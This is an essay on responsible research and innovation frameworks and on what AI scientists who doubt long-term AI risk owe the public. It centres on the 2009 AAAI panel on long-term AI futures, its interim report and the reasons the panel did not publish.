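# What scientists owe critics and the public when they reject forecasts of long-term AI risk

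## What responsible research and innovation asks of scientists

Many AI researchers think the public's gravest fears about their field, such as humans losing control of very capable AI systems or going extinct because of them, are mistaken. A scientist who holds this view might owe the people who have these fears an explanation of her reasons, a hearing, or a say in what researchers study, or she might owe them nothing beyond doing her own work well.

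Researchers have usually called these dangers "long-term risk", a label that fits less well now that many forecasters expect such systems within years. How scientists should treat people who worry about their work is an older question. Britain and the European Union have a semi-official literature on it, known as responsible research and innovation (RRI), a set of frameworks for steering science openly, with the public taking part, towards ends that society wants. The people who wrote them were thinking of crops, nanoparticles and the climate, but they faced much the same problem.

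### Origins

Genetically modified crops did much to create the demand for responsible research and innovation. Carrier and Irzik (2019), in *Responsible research and innovation*, describe how taxpayers subsidised the development of such crops and the research succeeded, but public resistance kept the results out of use in Europe. The objections came after the money had been spent, when the crops could only be accepted or rejected. Griessler, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation*, add the case of mad cow disease, which is more relevant here. British ministers assured people for years that beef was safe, and people trusted official reassurance less after the government announced in 1996 that the disease was probably linked to a fatal human brain disease.

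The European Commission responded with a 2001 white paper that tied the EU's legitimacy to public participation, and from 2002 with a funding line for work on science and society. In the same years, scientists and funders worried that nanotechnology would meet the same public opposition as genetically modified crops, and this time they wanted the difficult questions asked before the products existed. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came next. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten tested the framework they describe in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) on one of the first large geoengineering projects that the UK research councils funded.

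Around 2010 the European Commission cut back its science-and-society staff, and the remaining officials needed a way to make their work look politically relevant. One of them recalled that the phrase "responsible research and innovation" came out of a day-long brainstorming meeting. Griessler and colleagues repeat another scholar's term for it, a "survival strategy".

In 2011 René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, defined RRI as an open process in which innovators and other groups in society become responsive to one another, so that an innovation and the products that come from it are ethically acceptable, sustainable and wanted. People who quote this definition against scientists tend to skip the fact that it also requires critics and worried citizens to listen.

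Von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, points out that states test products for safety, quality and efficacy but leave the market to decide whether they are beneficial. He proposes taking the "right impacts" of research from the Treaty on European Union, whose aims include social justice, sustainable development and a high level of environmental protection. Europeans have already agreed to those aims democratically, so nobody has to settle first what a good life is. This helps in choosing between research programmes, but it helps much less when people share an aim, as nearly everyone does with human survival, and disagree about whether anything threatens it.

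### The four dimensions

Stilgoe and colleagues took as a starting point the questions that members of the public put to scientists about new technologies. They sorted them by whether the worry concerns the product, the process behind it or the purpose. In slightly reworded form, the questions are these:

| Product | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the benefits and who bears the risks? | Who should write the standards, and how should they apply them? | Why do the researchers want to do this? |
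| What other effects can we foresee? | How do we define and measure risk and benefit? | Are their motives open, and do they serve the public? |
| How could those effects change later? | Who controls it? | Who benefits? |
| What do we not know? | Who takes part? | What do they stand to gain? |
| What may we never find out? | Who answers for it if something goes wrong? | What could we do instead? |
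| | How do we know we are right? | |

Hardly any of these questions are requests for a technical briefing. The last one in the middle column applies most strongly to a sceptical scientist, meaning here a researcher who judges long-term AI risk to be low. It is a process question because the person asking wants to know how the scientists reached their conclusion and what would have shown them that it was wrong, and saying that they work in the field does not answer that.

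The framework itself has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

Anticipation means exploring what research might lead to without claiming to predict it. In one technique, scenario work, a group writes several different futures in which the research succeeds, then works backwards from each to find the early decisions that led there. Carrier and Irzik stress that the exercise includes possible pathways as well as likely ones, with wide uncertainty around all of them. A sceptical scientist can therefore work through a loss-of-control scenario without raising her estimate of its probability, but she cannot easily exclude it for being improbable.

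Reflexivity means publicly examining one's own assumptions, motives and framing. Some laboratories bring in a social scientist or philosopher to discuss decisions with researchers as they make them, asking what prompted the choice, what they are weighing, what else they could do, and who would be affected. In a dispute about AI risk, motive is the uncomfortable part, because a researcher whose career depends on AI going ahead has a reason to find the danger small, while one whose grant pays for the study of catastrophe has a reason to find it large. These interests don't settle who is right, but researchers should disclose them.

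Inclusion means letting stakeholders and members of the public help frame the question as well as respond to it. In a citizens' jury, for example, a small group chosen to resemble the wider population hears and cross-examines witnesses over several days, then writes up its conclusions. Carrier and Irzik complain that writers on RRI often treat stakeholders and the public as one group, though a company or patient group may be pursuing its own interest while an ordinary citizen may be judging for the common good. The complaint also applies to AI, where companies and campaign groups are easy to find and invite, but a jury of twenty citizens takes months to organise.

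Responsiveness is the dimension closest to the scientist's problem. Stilgoe and colleagues note that to respond means both to react and to answer. Reacting is changing course when new knowledge or public values call for it. A funder can build this in with a stage-gate, which splits a project into steps and has an independent panel decide before each one whether the work may continue. Answering is replying to what people have raised. A scientist who has heard a fear, considered it and found no cause to change her research does not need to react, but she still has something to answer. The meaning of "respond" alone does not determine how full her answer must be or whether it has to include her reasons.

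These four dimensions are one of many versions of responsible innovation. Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible innovation scholarship*, reviewed ten years of the field's main journal and listed more than sixty related frameworks and approaches, from care ethics to "slow innovation". They call responsible innovation a contested concept, open to considerable interpretation. Anyone who claims that "RRI requires" something of AI researchers should therefore say which version they mean.

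### The UK funder's version

For scientists in Britain, the most important version of responsible research and innovation is AREA, which stands for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. It belongs to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research in fields including computing. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten all helped produce it, and the council last updated its text in January 2026.

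EPSRC's first three steps follow the 2013 paper closely. EPSRC asks researchers to describe and analyse possible impacts, intended or not, without trying to predict them. It then asks them to reflect on their purposes and motivations, and on the associated uncertainties, "areas of ignorance", assumptions and framings, and to open all of this to wider debate "in an inclusive way". The fourth step is "act" where the paper has responsiveness, and EPSRC explains it as using the earlier steps to influence the direction of the research. This keeps the sense of responsiveness as reacting but drops the sense of answering.

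The council also lists what it expects of the people it funds:

- to work ethically and within the law;
- to reflect on their personal and collective motives for doing the research;
- to anticipate, reflect and engage on the wider impacts and value of their work, entering into dialogue with the public and others "where appropriate" and respecting other people's views;
- to tell the council and their own institution about concerns, dilemmas and opportunities that come to light.

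The only duty to report, the last on the list, is to the funder and the university. The council promises to alert government and regulators to emerging issues and to seek broader debate early. The framework does not require anyone to tell the people who raised a concern what became of it.

EPSRC's wording is deliberately loose. The council says that it does not wish to be prescriptive, and that detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted" in some cases and highly recommended or even required in others. Its guidance for health research, *Research integrity in healthcare technologies*, also rules out any "prescriptive overarching checklist". There is a fair case for this flexibility, because the council funds both pure mathematics and robotics, and a rule strict enough for robotics would make little sense for pure mathematics.

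It works badly for the dispute over long-term risk, though, because the researcher initially decides whether dialogue is appropriate or premature. If she thinks fear of losing control of AI is baseless, she will probably also think public discussion of it is premature, so her own position in the dispute will determine whether she has to discuss it.

The expectations also concern the impacts of researchers' own work. On a natural reading, the framework does not apply to a specialist in medical imaging who tells a newspaper that superintelligence is a fantasy, because she is not talking about her work, but it does apply to a researcher who builds general-purpose AI agents, because the fear is about where her own research leads.

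### Standing in funding policy today

RRI is still in use in Britain, and is applied more firmly in practice than the AREA text suggests. In *Responsible innovation*, updated in July 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body over the research councils, recommends AREA to researchers. For companies, it recommends PAS 440, a published standard that provides guidance. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* describes training in the subject as mandatory for doctoral students in EPSRC-funded centres.

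The strongest requirement is in the application form. UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, updated in September 2026, requires most applicants to set out the ethical and RRI implications of their project, and assessors judge the answer. An applicant who sees no such issues has to "explain why". So British research policy already requires some scientists to give reasons for thinking that there is nothing to worry about, but they owe those reasons to a panel of assessors rather than to the public, and only about the project they want funded.

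RRI has had a harder time in the EU than in the UK. Griessler and colleagues trace its rise and fall through the EU's multi-year research programmes. Under Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020), RRI was a theme for the whole programme and had a dedicated budget line of €462 million, although the Commission had left it out of its first proposal and the European Parliament put it back. In 2015 a new research commissioner announced a rival slogan built around openness. In 2019 the unit responsible for RRI was merged into one for open science, and by then its staff had fallen from 140 to 40.

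In Horizon Europe, which began in 2021, RRI has no dedicated programme line and has almost disappeared from the founding legal texts. It remains as one operational objective and in a non-binding recital in the preamble, under which citizens and civil society should help to design research agendas that address their "concerns, needs and expectations". Braun and Griessler, in *More democratic research and innovation*, objected to the loss of the programme line while Horizon Europe was still a proposal, but their objection had little effect.

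Legislators are now negotiating the programme for 2028 to 2034. The July 2025 proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, defines open science to include involving citizens and end users in research. The 2026 text from the Council of the European Union lists among its aims scientific leadership, competitiveness, resilience, sovereignty, sustainability and social cohesion. The proposed programme therefore keeps the idea of public involvement, alongside many other aims, but no longer uses the label "responsible research and innovation".

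EU officials' idea of RRI also drifted, and in practice they reduced it to five "keys": gender equality, public engagement, science education, open access and ethics governance. Scholars who took EU money complained that the keys had more to do with bureaucracy than with the original idea, and some of them addressed the keys in their official reports while writing what they liked in journals. An AI laboratory could do well on several of the five without replying to a critic. According to Griessler and colleagues, most working researchers have never heard of RRI in any form.

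### The deficit model

All versions of RRI reject what social scientists call the deficit model, the assumption that public worry about science comes from ignorance and that information will relieve it. On this model, a scientist's duty is to find out what people have got wrong and tell them the facts in plain language.

The assumption comes naturally to anyone who knows a subject well, and it persists. An official at the Commission told interviewers that some colleagues had "old physicist" syndrome, meaning that when faced with a problem between science and society, they asked how to make young people like science. Griessler and colleagues also quote a scholar's satirical picture of this outlook, in which science is a train on the right track and citizens are ungrateful protesters standing on the rails. Even the current British guidance shows a trace of it. UKRI lists reducing barriers to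 "adoption and diffusion" among the aims of responsible innovation, and public fear is one such barrier.

One reason social scientists reject the model is that knowledge does not reliably remove distrust. Carrier and Irzik cite surveys in which science-literate people doubted research on everyday matters such as nutrition and vaccines, often on the grounds that scientists depend on their sponsors. More facts from the same scientists will not address that concern.

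Sometimes the public also knows something that the experts do not. The standard example is sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in the English Lake District, near the Sellafield nuclear plant, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists said the contamination would pass within weeks, because they assumed a type of soil that the upland farms did not have. It lasted for years. The farmers knew their land and had seen the experts be confidently wrong about it, so their distrust was reasonable.

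People can also agree on the evidence but disagree about which mistake would be worse. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Carrier and Irzik describe work on the controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Parents and scientists in that controversy seem to have weighed the two possible errors differently. Parents who demanded more proof of safety than the scientists thought necessary were not always misreading the data.

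In the vaccine example, many people who feared the vaccine were wrong on the facts, because it does not cause autism. A scientist can reject the deficit model and still accept that some public fears are unfounded and that information can help. But she cannot assume in advance that ignorance is the whole problem. In the AI case, she would have to find out whether people's fear rests on a technical claim she can rebut, on distrust of the companies, or on the view that even a small chance of extinction is too much. Each calls for a different reply, and a fact sheet can resolve only the first.

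Carrier and Irzik go further than most writers on RRI, arguing that responsible science must correct people's expectations as well as serve their aspirations, and must refuse to go along with wishful thinking. The same presumably applies to unfounded fears, so on their account a scientist who privately thinks a fear is baseless but goes along with it in public is also failing in her responsibility.

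### The missing duty

Responsible research and innovation does not expressly require a scientist to explain why she disagrees with a public fear. Von Schomberg's definition, the four dimensions, the AREA framework and UKRI's application questions contain no such requirement, and the Horizon Europe recital refers only to research that addresses citizens' concerns.

Several passages come close to requiring scientists to explain why they reject a forecast. "How do we know we are right?" is a request for reasons, but it comes from the public, and no rule requires scientists to answer it. Responding includes answering, but an answer can be short. Applicants to UKRI who see no issues must explain why, but only to assessors. Together, these passages support a decent argument that sceptical scientists owe the public an explanation. But the phrase "where appropriate", the freedom to call a discussion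 premature, and the warning against wishful thinking can be used to argue that they owe the public only accurate information.

In 2009, before the RRI frameworks existed, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, reported that its members were on the whole sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Even if the frameworks had existed and had applied to an American learned society, their wording would not have expressly required the panel to publish its reasons.

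## The 2009 AAAI panel and the reasons it did not publish

The AAAI panel brought together some of the best-known researchers in the field, with an explicit brief to respond to public fears about AI. They concluded that the worst fears were unlikely to come true and proposed explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, but no such explanation seems to have appeared.

### The panel and its brief

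Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and AAAI's president at the time, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-three other members: Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Peter Stone, David McAllester, Milind Tambe, David Waltz, Manuela Veloso, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich, Michael Wellman, David Parkes, Craig Boutilier, Sarit Kraus, Toru Ishida, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Greg Cooper and Tom Dean. The panel included no one whose forecasts it was to assess.

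The brief called for "a review and response to concerns" about losing human control of intelligent machines. It said the panel's report would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". It also named two writers behind those anxieties, the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

Good argued in 1965 that a machine far surpassing every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes his argument. Vinge's term, "singularity", is vaguer and usually means the point at which machines become so capable that nobody can usefully predict what happens next.

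The members divided into three subgroups:

| Subgroup | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control, guidelines | David McAllester | Intelligence explosion, singularity, loss of control |
| Potentially disruptive advances | Milind Tambe | Privacy, collaboration between people and machines, malicious use |
| Ethical and legal challenges | David Waltz | Liability, high-stakes decisions in medicine and war, machines that imitate emotion |

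After several months of emails and calls, nineteen of the panel's twenty-five members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On 15 July the chairs and six other members briefed their colleagues in a one-hour session in Pasadena. The conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), describes the session as highlights of the deliberations. The *New York Times* put the panel on its front page on 26 July, and the chairs' interim report followed in August.

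### What the chairs reported

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, devoted four paragraphs to long-term fears. They reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

The chairs used "overall" to summarise the opinions of twenty-five people, without giving a vote, a probability or a period of years. A member who thought an intelligence explosion was impossible and one who gave it a five per cent chance this century could both have accepted the sentence.

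The panel's members nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take. The chairs expected such technical work to clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

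McAllester's subgroup then suggested telling individuals and organisations that radical outcomes were unlikely, and giving them "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". It also suggested educating outsiders about AI's promise and turning attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

These recommendations are in tension. Some members thought that nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion properly, and the chairs expected further research to show how likely one was, but the subgroup was already prepared to tell the public that the likelihood was low. People can reasonably doubt a forecast that is still vague, but their reasons then matter more, and the chairs did not give the subgroup's reasons.

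### The missing argument

Several passages in the interim report look like the start of an argument that the report does not finish. Horvitz and Selman connect the fear of losing control with popular novels and films. That connection may explain why people have the fear, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is correct. They write that members reviewed earlier work on intelligence explosions, but they do not say which step of Good's reasoning the members rejected. Members also reviewed research on controlling autonomous systems, some of it similar to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, but the chairs do not claim that such controls would work on a machine cleverer than its designers.

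The chairs come closest to giving a reason near the end, in a passage about something else, where they remark that AI scientists openly call progress in their field "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a respectable reason to think that dangerous systems are a long way off, but it does not show that people would keep control of such systems once they existed. The chairs also never present it as the basis for the panel's scepticism.

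A critic needs to know which reason the panel had in mind, because each calls for a different reply. If members thought capable AI was many decades away, a critic could watch for signs of faster progress. If they thought self-improving machines would soon run into diminishing returns, she could dispute that mechanism. If they were relying on controls, she could ask for a demonstration that the controls work.

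Even a brief reason gives critics something to examine. A few days after the newspaper story, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote a short blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), saying that there would never be a singularity because human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can do. Readers asked him in what way people exceed a computer, whether he could state the claim more formally, and whether he was rejecting the Church–Turing thesis, the standard claim that a simple idealised computer can carry out any possible computation. Fortnow's argument was thin, but his readers could question specific parts of it, which the AAAI panel's readers could not do with the panel's conclusions.

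### No final report

Horvitz and Selman called their 2009 text an interim report and wrote that the panel's final report had yet to come out. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* was still an interim report when Springer reprinted it in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and it still included the sentence about the final report.

The panel presumably never finished a final report, or at least never released one. AAAI's page for the panel, which was online in 2026, has the chairs' report, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and the *New York Times* article. Microsoft's research division also lists a set of highlights, Horvitz and Selman's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*. Grosz, a panel member, referred readers to the AAAI page for the findings in slides for a 2015 conference, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, and again with Stone in *A Century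 Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AAAI did publish a report on the future of AI research in March 2025, introduced in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), but it came from a new study under a different president.

None of the chairs has publicly explained the gap, but two explanations are plausible. One is that Horvitz moved on to a larger project. In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), he recalled that many of the panel's topics "would not be easy to address in a single setting", which led him to set up the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford University. The other is that the panel was meant mainly for the field itself. Grosz and Stone describe the intention as "a largely field-internal reflection", and a learned society may fairly hold a discussion among its own members without publishing every argument. That defence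 is weaker because AAAI published the conclusion and McAllester's subgroup proposed telling outsiders about it.

Critics did reply. Bill Hibbard's *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010) quoted the outreach proposal as an example of experts trying to soothe the public. In the 2012 book, the engineer Itamar Arel thought the panel's report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that one might still come fairly soon, and cited deep learning, then a niche method, as an example of the brain-inspired work he found promising. He thought simply dismissing human-level AI might turn out to be a mistake "of epic proportions". Vinge, whose own forecasts the panel had reviewed, was friendlier. He agreed with the chairs that it was important to help people and machines collaborate, and added that talk of the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster.

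### What the panel's leaders said later

In January 2011 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, asked for help finding a half-remembered conference report on mainstream views of the subject. Another user found the interim report and emailed McAllester, who had chaired the relevant subgroup, to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale. With McAllester's permission, the second user posted his answer in *Open Thread, January 2011*, a discussion that Crowley (2011) had opened on 10 January. The post is the only public record of the exchange.

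McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording. He added that he thought nobody should dismiss the idea of "an AI chain reaction" within a few decades, and that he was doing all he could to bring one about. In the part of the email the user posted, he did not say whether anyone had shared the rationale.

By "chain reaction" McAllester meant a computer that builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. This is roughly what Good had described, and McAllester declined to dismiss it. He already held this view before the interim report came out. In a post of 31 July 2009, Fortnow reported McAllester saying that computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. The chair of the subgroup on loss of control therefore disagreed with the report's main message when the panel's chairs published it, and the report did not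 mention his disagreement.

Slate Star Codex quotes him calling self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario", but also arguing that the early stages of general AI would be safe and would give researchers a chance to test ways of keeping later systems friendly. A report that included both points would have been more useful to the public than one that said experts were comfortable, and it probably would not have been more frightening.

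Horvitz also sounded less certain than the report when he spoke to the American broadcaster NPR. The forum post *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* (arundelo, 2011) dates the segment to the same week as McAllester's email. Horvitz doubted that the virtual receptionists of the day could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. When the interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, Horvitz said, "Well, no." He explained that there had been a mix of views and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

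By 2014 he had moved from reassuring people that the danger was unlikely to treating it as an open question. In *Reflections and Framing* he asked whether such outcomes were possible, what paths might lead to them and what research would help. He wrote that anxieties about loss of control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", though he still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to matter more than the concerns some people had raised.

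Selman described a wider change of opinion in his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, which compare the panel with the field "5 years later". He recalled that the general feeling in 2009 favoured careful study without much urgency. Panel members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

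His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades researchers had built methods for planning, reasoning and learning on the assumption that another system would give the machine a picture of its surroundings, but no system could. Selman described even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, as driving "blind". Once computers could see and hear, researchers could use the older methods all at once. The advance came largely from neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had given up on neural networks.

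Selman also wrote down what he thought machines still could not do. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". The reader has to work out which object "it" refers to. Current language models can do this easily. Anyone who read the slides at the time could have followed progress on that problem and seen when one of Selman's reasons for caution no longer applied.

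### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar is famous in science for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman said they chose it mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they also wanted the association with the 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report for scientists and the public that was as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975.

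"However, the symbolism stops there," they wrote. The biologists had faced urgent developments and had recently paused their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and some panel members thought the sense of urgency was among non-experts, stirred up by works such as Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film based on it.

In 2009 the chairs had seen less need for action than at the 1975 meeting. In his slides from a few years later, Selman also contrasted AI with that meeting, but he worried that nobody knew which action would work. The biologists' experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments went a significant way towards dealing with them. AI had no equivalent measures. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would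 find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition.

### How the panel measures up

By the later standards of responsible research and innovation, the panel did well on anticipation. According to McAllester, most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI, so it took some independence for a learned society to spend a year on what success might bring. The panel was right to call for research on verifying how complex systems behave, and to warn that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to build malware that learns about its victims. The chairs gave that warning before they knew of any such attempt.

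The panel's record on inclusion and reflexivity is weaker. The chairs wanted to engage ethicists, psychologists and lawyers on legal liability and machines that imitate emotion, but on loss of control they wanted to educate people outside the field. The second approach is close to the deficit model. The chairs also considered where the public's fears came from but not where the panel's comfort came from, although nearly all its members had built careers on AI research.

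The panel responded to the public's concern by recommending research, but did not answer the concern itself. AAAI gave an email address for comments on the study, though its page shows no comments or replies. A page or two of reasons, published with McAllester's dissent, would have met most of the need for an answer. If slow progress was the main reason, readers could then have seen by about 2014 that the panel's conclusion needed re-examining, because Selman was by then describing machines that had begun to see and hear.

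## The view that sceptical scientists owe reasons and a hearing

The chairs of the AAAI panel told the public that AI scientists were comfortable about the long-term future, but they did not publish the scientists' reasons. On one view of responsible research and innovation, the panel owed the public more. On this view, a scientist who publicly rejects a fear about her field should explain why, answer informed criticism of her explanation, and let the public help decide which fears scientists examine. No framework contains this rule explicitly, so anyone who holds the view has to build it from what the frameworks do contain.

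### Brundage's application of RRI to AI

Miles Brundage applied these frameworks to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016). He argued that most work on AI's social effects dealt with one application at a time and gave little guidance to researchers working on anything else, and he wanted the field to learn from the literature on nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering. He described three aspects of responsible AI research: considering social context and consequences when designing systems, reflecting on one's choice of applications and balance of theoretical and applied work, and engaging the public to learn what people want from AI and to work out what they "need to know about it". The chapter cites the AAAI panel's interim report.

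None of the three aspects is specifically about scientists who reject a public fear, but the last comes close. Brundage's (2019) dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, restates the three as questions that researchers and engineers should "ask and answer". One of them is what the public wants from AI, and what the public, policymakers, educators and others need to know. Fact sheets alone would not be enough for someone deciding whether to believe an expert's reassurance, who also needs to know what it is based on, particularly when other experts disagree. Brundage describes frequent attempts to use the "expertise and prestige" of AI researchers both to dismiss worries about superintelligent AI and to support them, with writers regularly claiming to speak for the whole discipline. When both sides can cite eminent researchers, readers need the researchers' arguments,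 because eminence does little to help them decide whom to believe.

Brundage was applying RRI frameworks to fears about AI, but he said in *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014) that people in the field were not very interested in an intelligence explosion or in existential risk from AI. Social scientists typically found apocalyptic visions implausible and treated them as "sociological objects of analysis", asking why people had them instead of assessing the risk. Brundage thought this might be partly because they did not know the arguments and partly because of the long record of failed technological forecasts. The AAAI chairs had done something similar when they connected the fear of losing control with novels and films. If the frameworks require scientists to consider a fear on its merits, many of the scholars who promoted them were not doing so either.

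### From reflexivity to a duty to explain

The duty to explain is the easiest of the three to derive. Reflexivity requires scientists to examine their assumptions in public. A judgement that loss of control is unlikely rests on assumptions, for example about how fast AI will improve or how well engineers will be able to correct it. To examine those assumptions in public, a scientist must state them, and once she has also shown how they lead to her conclusion, she has given her reasons.

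The first part of this argument comes from the frameworks, but the rest is inference. The frameworks' call for reflexivity covers a scientist's own research and its effects, so it does not apply to a medical-imaging specialist who comments on superintelligence. The argument extends to her only if we also assume that using a scientific reputation to reassure people brings the same obligation.

The other source is the word "respond", which Stilgoe and colleagues take to mean both answering and reacting. They do not say that an answer must contain reasons, but there is a good argument that it must. People who ask scientists how they know they are right have usually noticed that the scientists are confident, so they learn nothing new if they are told only that experts consider the danger remote.

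A sceptic's reason can be short and still give critics something to test. Brundage reports the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that developers can easily avoid many of the feared failures through careful engineering, with clear specifications of a system's capabilities, tasks, inputs and outputs. A critic can ask whether developers write such specifications. They mostly can't for today's general-purpose agents, which people use for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Bryson could reply that this is a complaint about how companies build agents and no reason to think that the danger is inherent in AI. The two would then be arguing about engineering practice, on which evidence is available.

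Reflexivity also covers consistency. Brundage borrows his supervisor David Guston's idea of a "politics of novelty", in which people describe a technology as new when they want funding and as ordinary when someone proposes to govern it. A researcher might promise in a grant application that her work will transform the economy, and tell a journalist that AI is just software. On this view, if she can reconcile the two statements, she should publish her explanation.

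### From responsiveness to a duty to engage

The duty to engage forbids a scientist from publishing her reasons once and never reading the replies. This duty comes from the other half of responsiveness, which is changing course.

Under the frameworks, scientists are explicitly expected to respond to new knowledge, and it is a small step to infer that this includes knowledge from people who disagree with them. People seldom search hard for faults in a judgement they are comfortable with, so a scientist is badly placed to find out alone whether new knowledge means she should change course. She should therefore hear informed critics, who do search for such faults.

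Getting from hearing criticism to answering it in public takes a larger inference, since a scientist could read every objection carefully and keep her thoughts to herself. The best support for a public answer is von Schomberg's definition, in which innovators and other groups in society become responsive to one another. Critics cannot respond to a scientist whose reaction they never see. But a definition is weak support for a duty, and von Schomberg was describing a process for steering innovation towards acceptable products. He did not mention arguments about forecasts.

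Engaging also means replying to what the critics argued. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Brundage wrote that mischaracterisations of the ideas of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes a similar complaint about coverage of a "robot uprising". According to the paper, attacks on people who voiced concern had created a largely inaccurate impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered, when their real disagreements were about subtler scenarios.

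The paper probably overstates the agreement. Brundage's dissertation lists several well-known researchers who thought such worries were misguided because the danger was too far off, nobody could usefully study it yet, or worrying about it distracted from more pressing problems. But the paper's point about scenarios is sound. A scientist who explains why robots will not turn on their makers out of hatred has not answered a critic who worries that a machine will competently pursue a badly specified goal.

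### From inclusion to a duty to include

The frameworks state fairly directly that the public should help frame the questions scientists ask about a technology. This rests on what Brundage calls a "foundational normative assumption", that people whom a technology widely affects should have a say in how it is governed, much as they do with laws. A reader who rejects this assumption will not accept the duty to include the public, and the frameworks offer little independent argument for that duty.

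On this view, the public should help decide which concerns to examine before experts reach a verdict, even when scientists consider some of those fears baseless. If scientists drew up the list themselves and then invited the public to discuss it, they would leave out whatever they had already judged unlikely, and the public would never get to discuss the fears in dispute. Twenty citizens can reasonably ask for a study of loss of control, but the verdict should rest with the experts, because a vote cannot change how likely that is.

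Brundage gives an example involving another remote catastrophe. NASA took part in events where a representative sample of lay people discussed asteroids, including how to defend the Earth against them. Participants studied introductory material, worked through scenarios and put questions to experts. The organisers gave them the experts' answers as anonymous text so that a famous name or a confident manner would not sway them. NASA had several real options to choose between, so the discussion could affect a decision.

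He contrasts this with the White House's public workshops on AI in 2016, two of which he attended. They were mostly lectures followed by questions, with a fairly narrow range of opinions about the future. Members of the public could attend but had little influence over what the speakers discussed. He also found that "inclusion" in AI often meant improving the field's gender and racial balance, a worthwhile aim that does not give people outside the field a say.

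*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, draws on the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph to argue that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough" to earn public trust. That is a strong claim to rest on three cases, but they do show that the public does not always trust the people who understand a technology best to oversee it. A sceptical scientist who both builds AI and declares it safe has the same problem.

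### Longino on criticism

The argument so far relies on documents by funders and policy scholars. Two philosophers of science independently reached similar conclusions, for reasons that should also matter to scientists who have no interest in RRI.

Helen Longino asked how science can be objective when every scientist brings assumptions to it. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and a whole community can share an assumption without noticing it. She concluded that objectivity is a property of communities and comes in degrees, depending on how well they expose their assumptions to criticism. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gave four conditions:

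- **Venues.** The community has publicly recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and gives criticism a status comparable to that of original research.
- **Uptake.** Members pay attention to criticism, and over time their beliefs change in response to it.
- **Shared standards.** Both sides can appeal to public standards for judging a claim, so that a criticism can be relevant or irrelevant.
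- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** The community judges arguments on their merits whatever the status of the person making them, though it may take differences in knowledge and ability into account.

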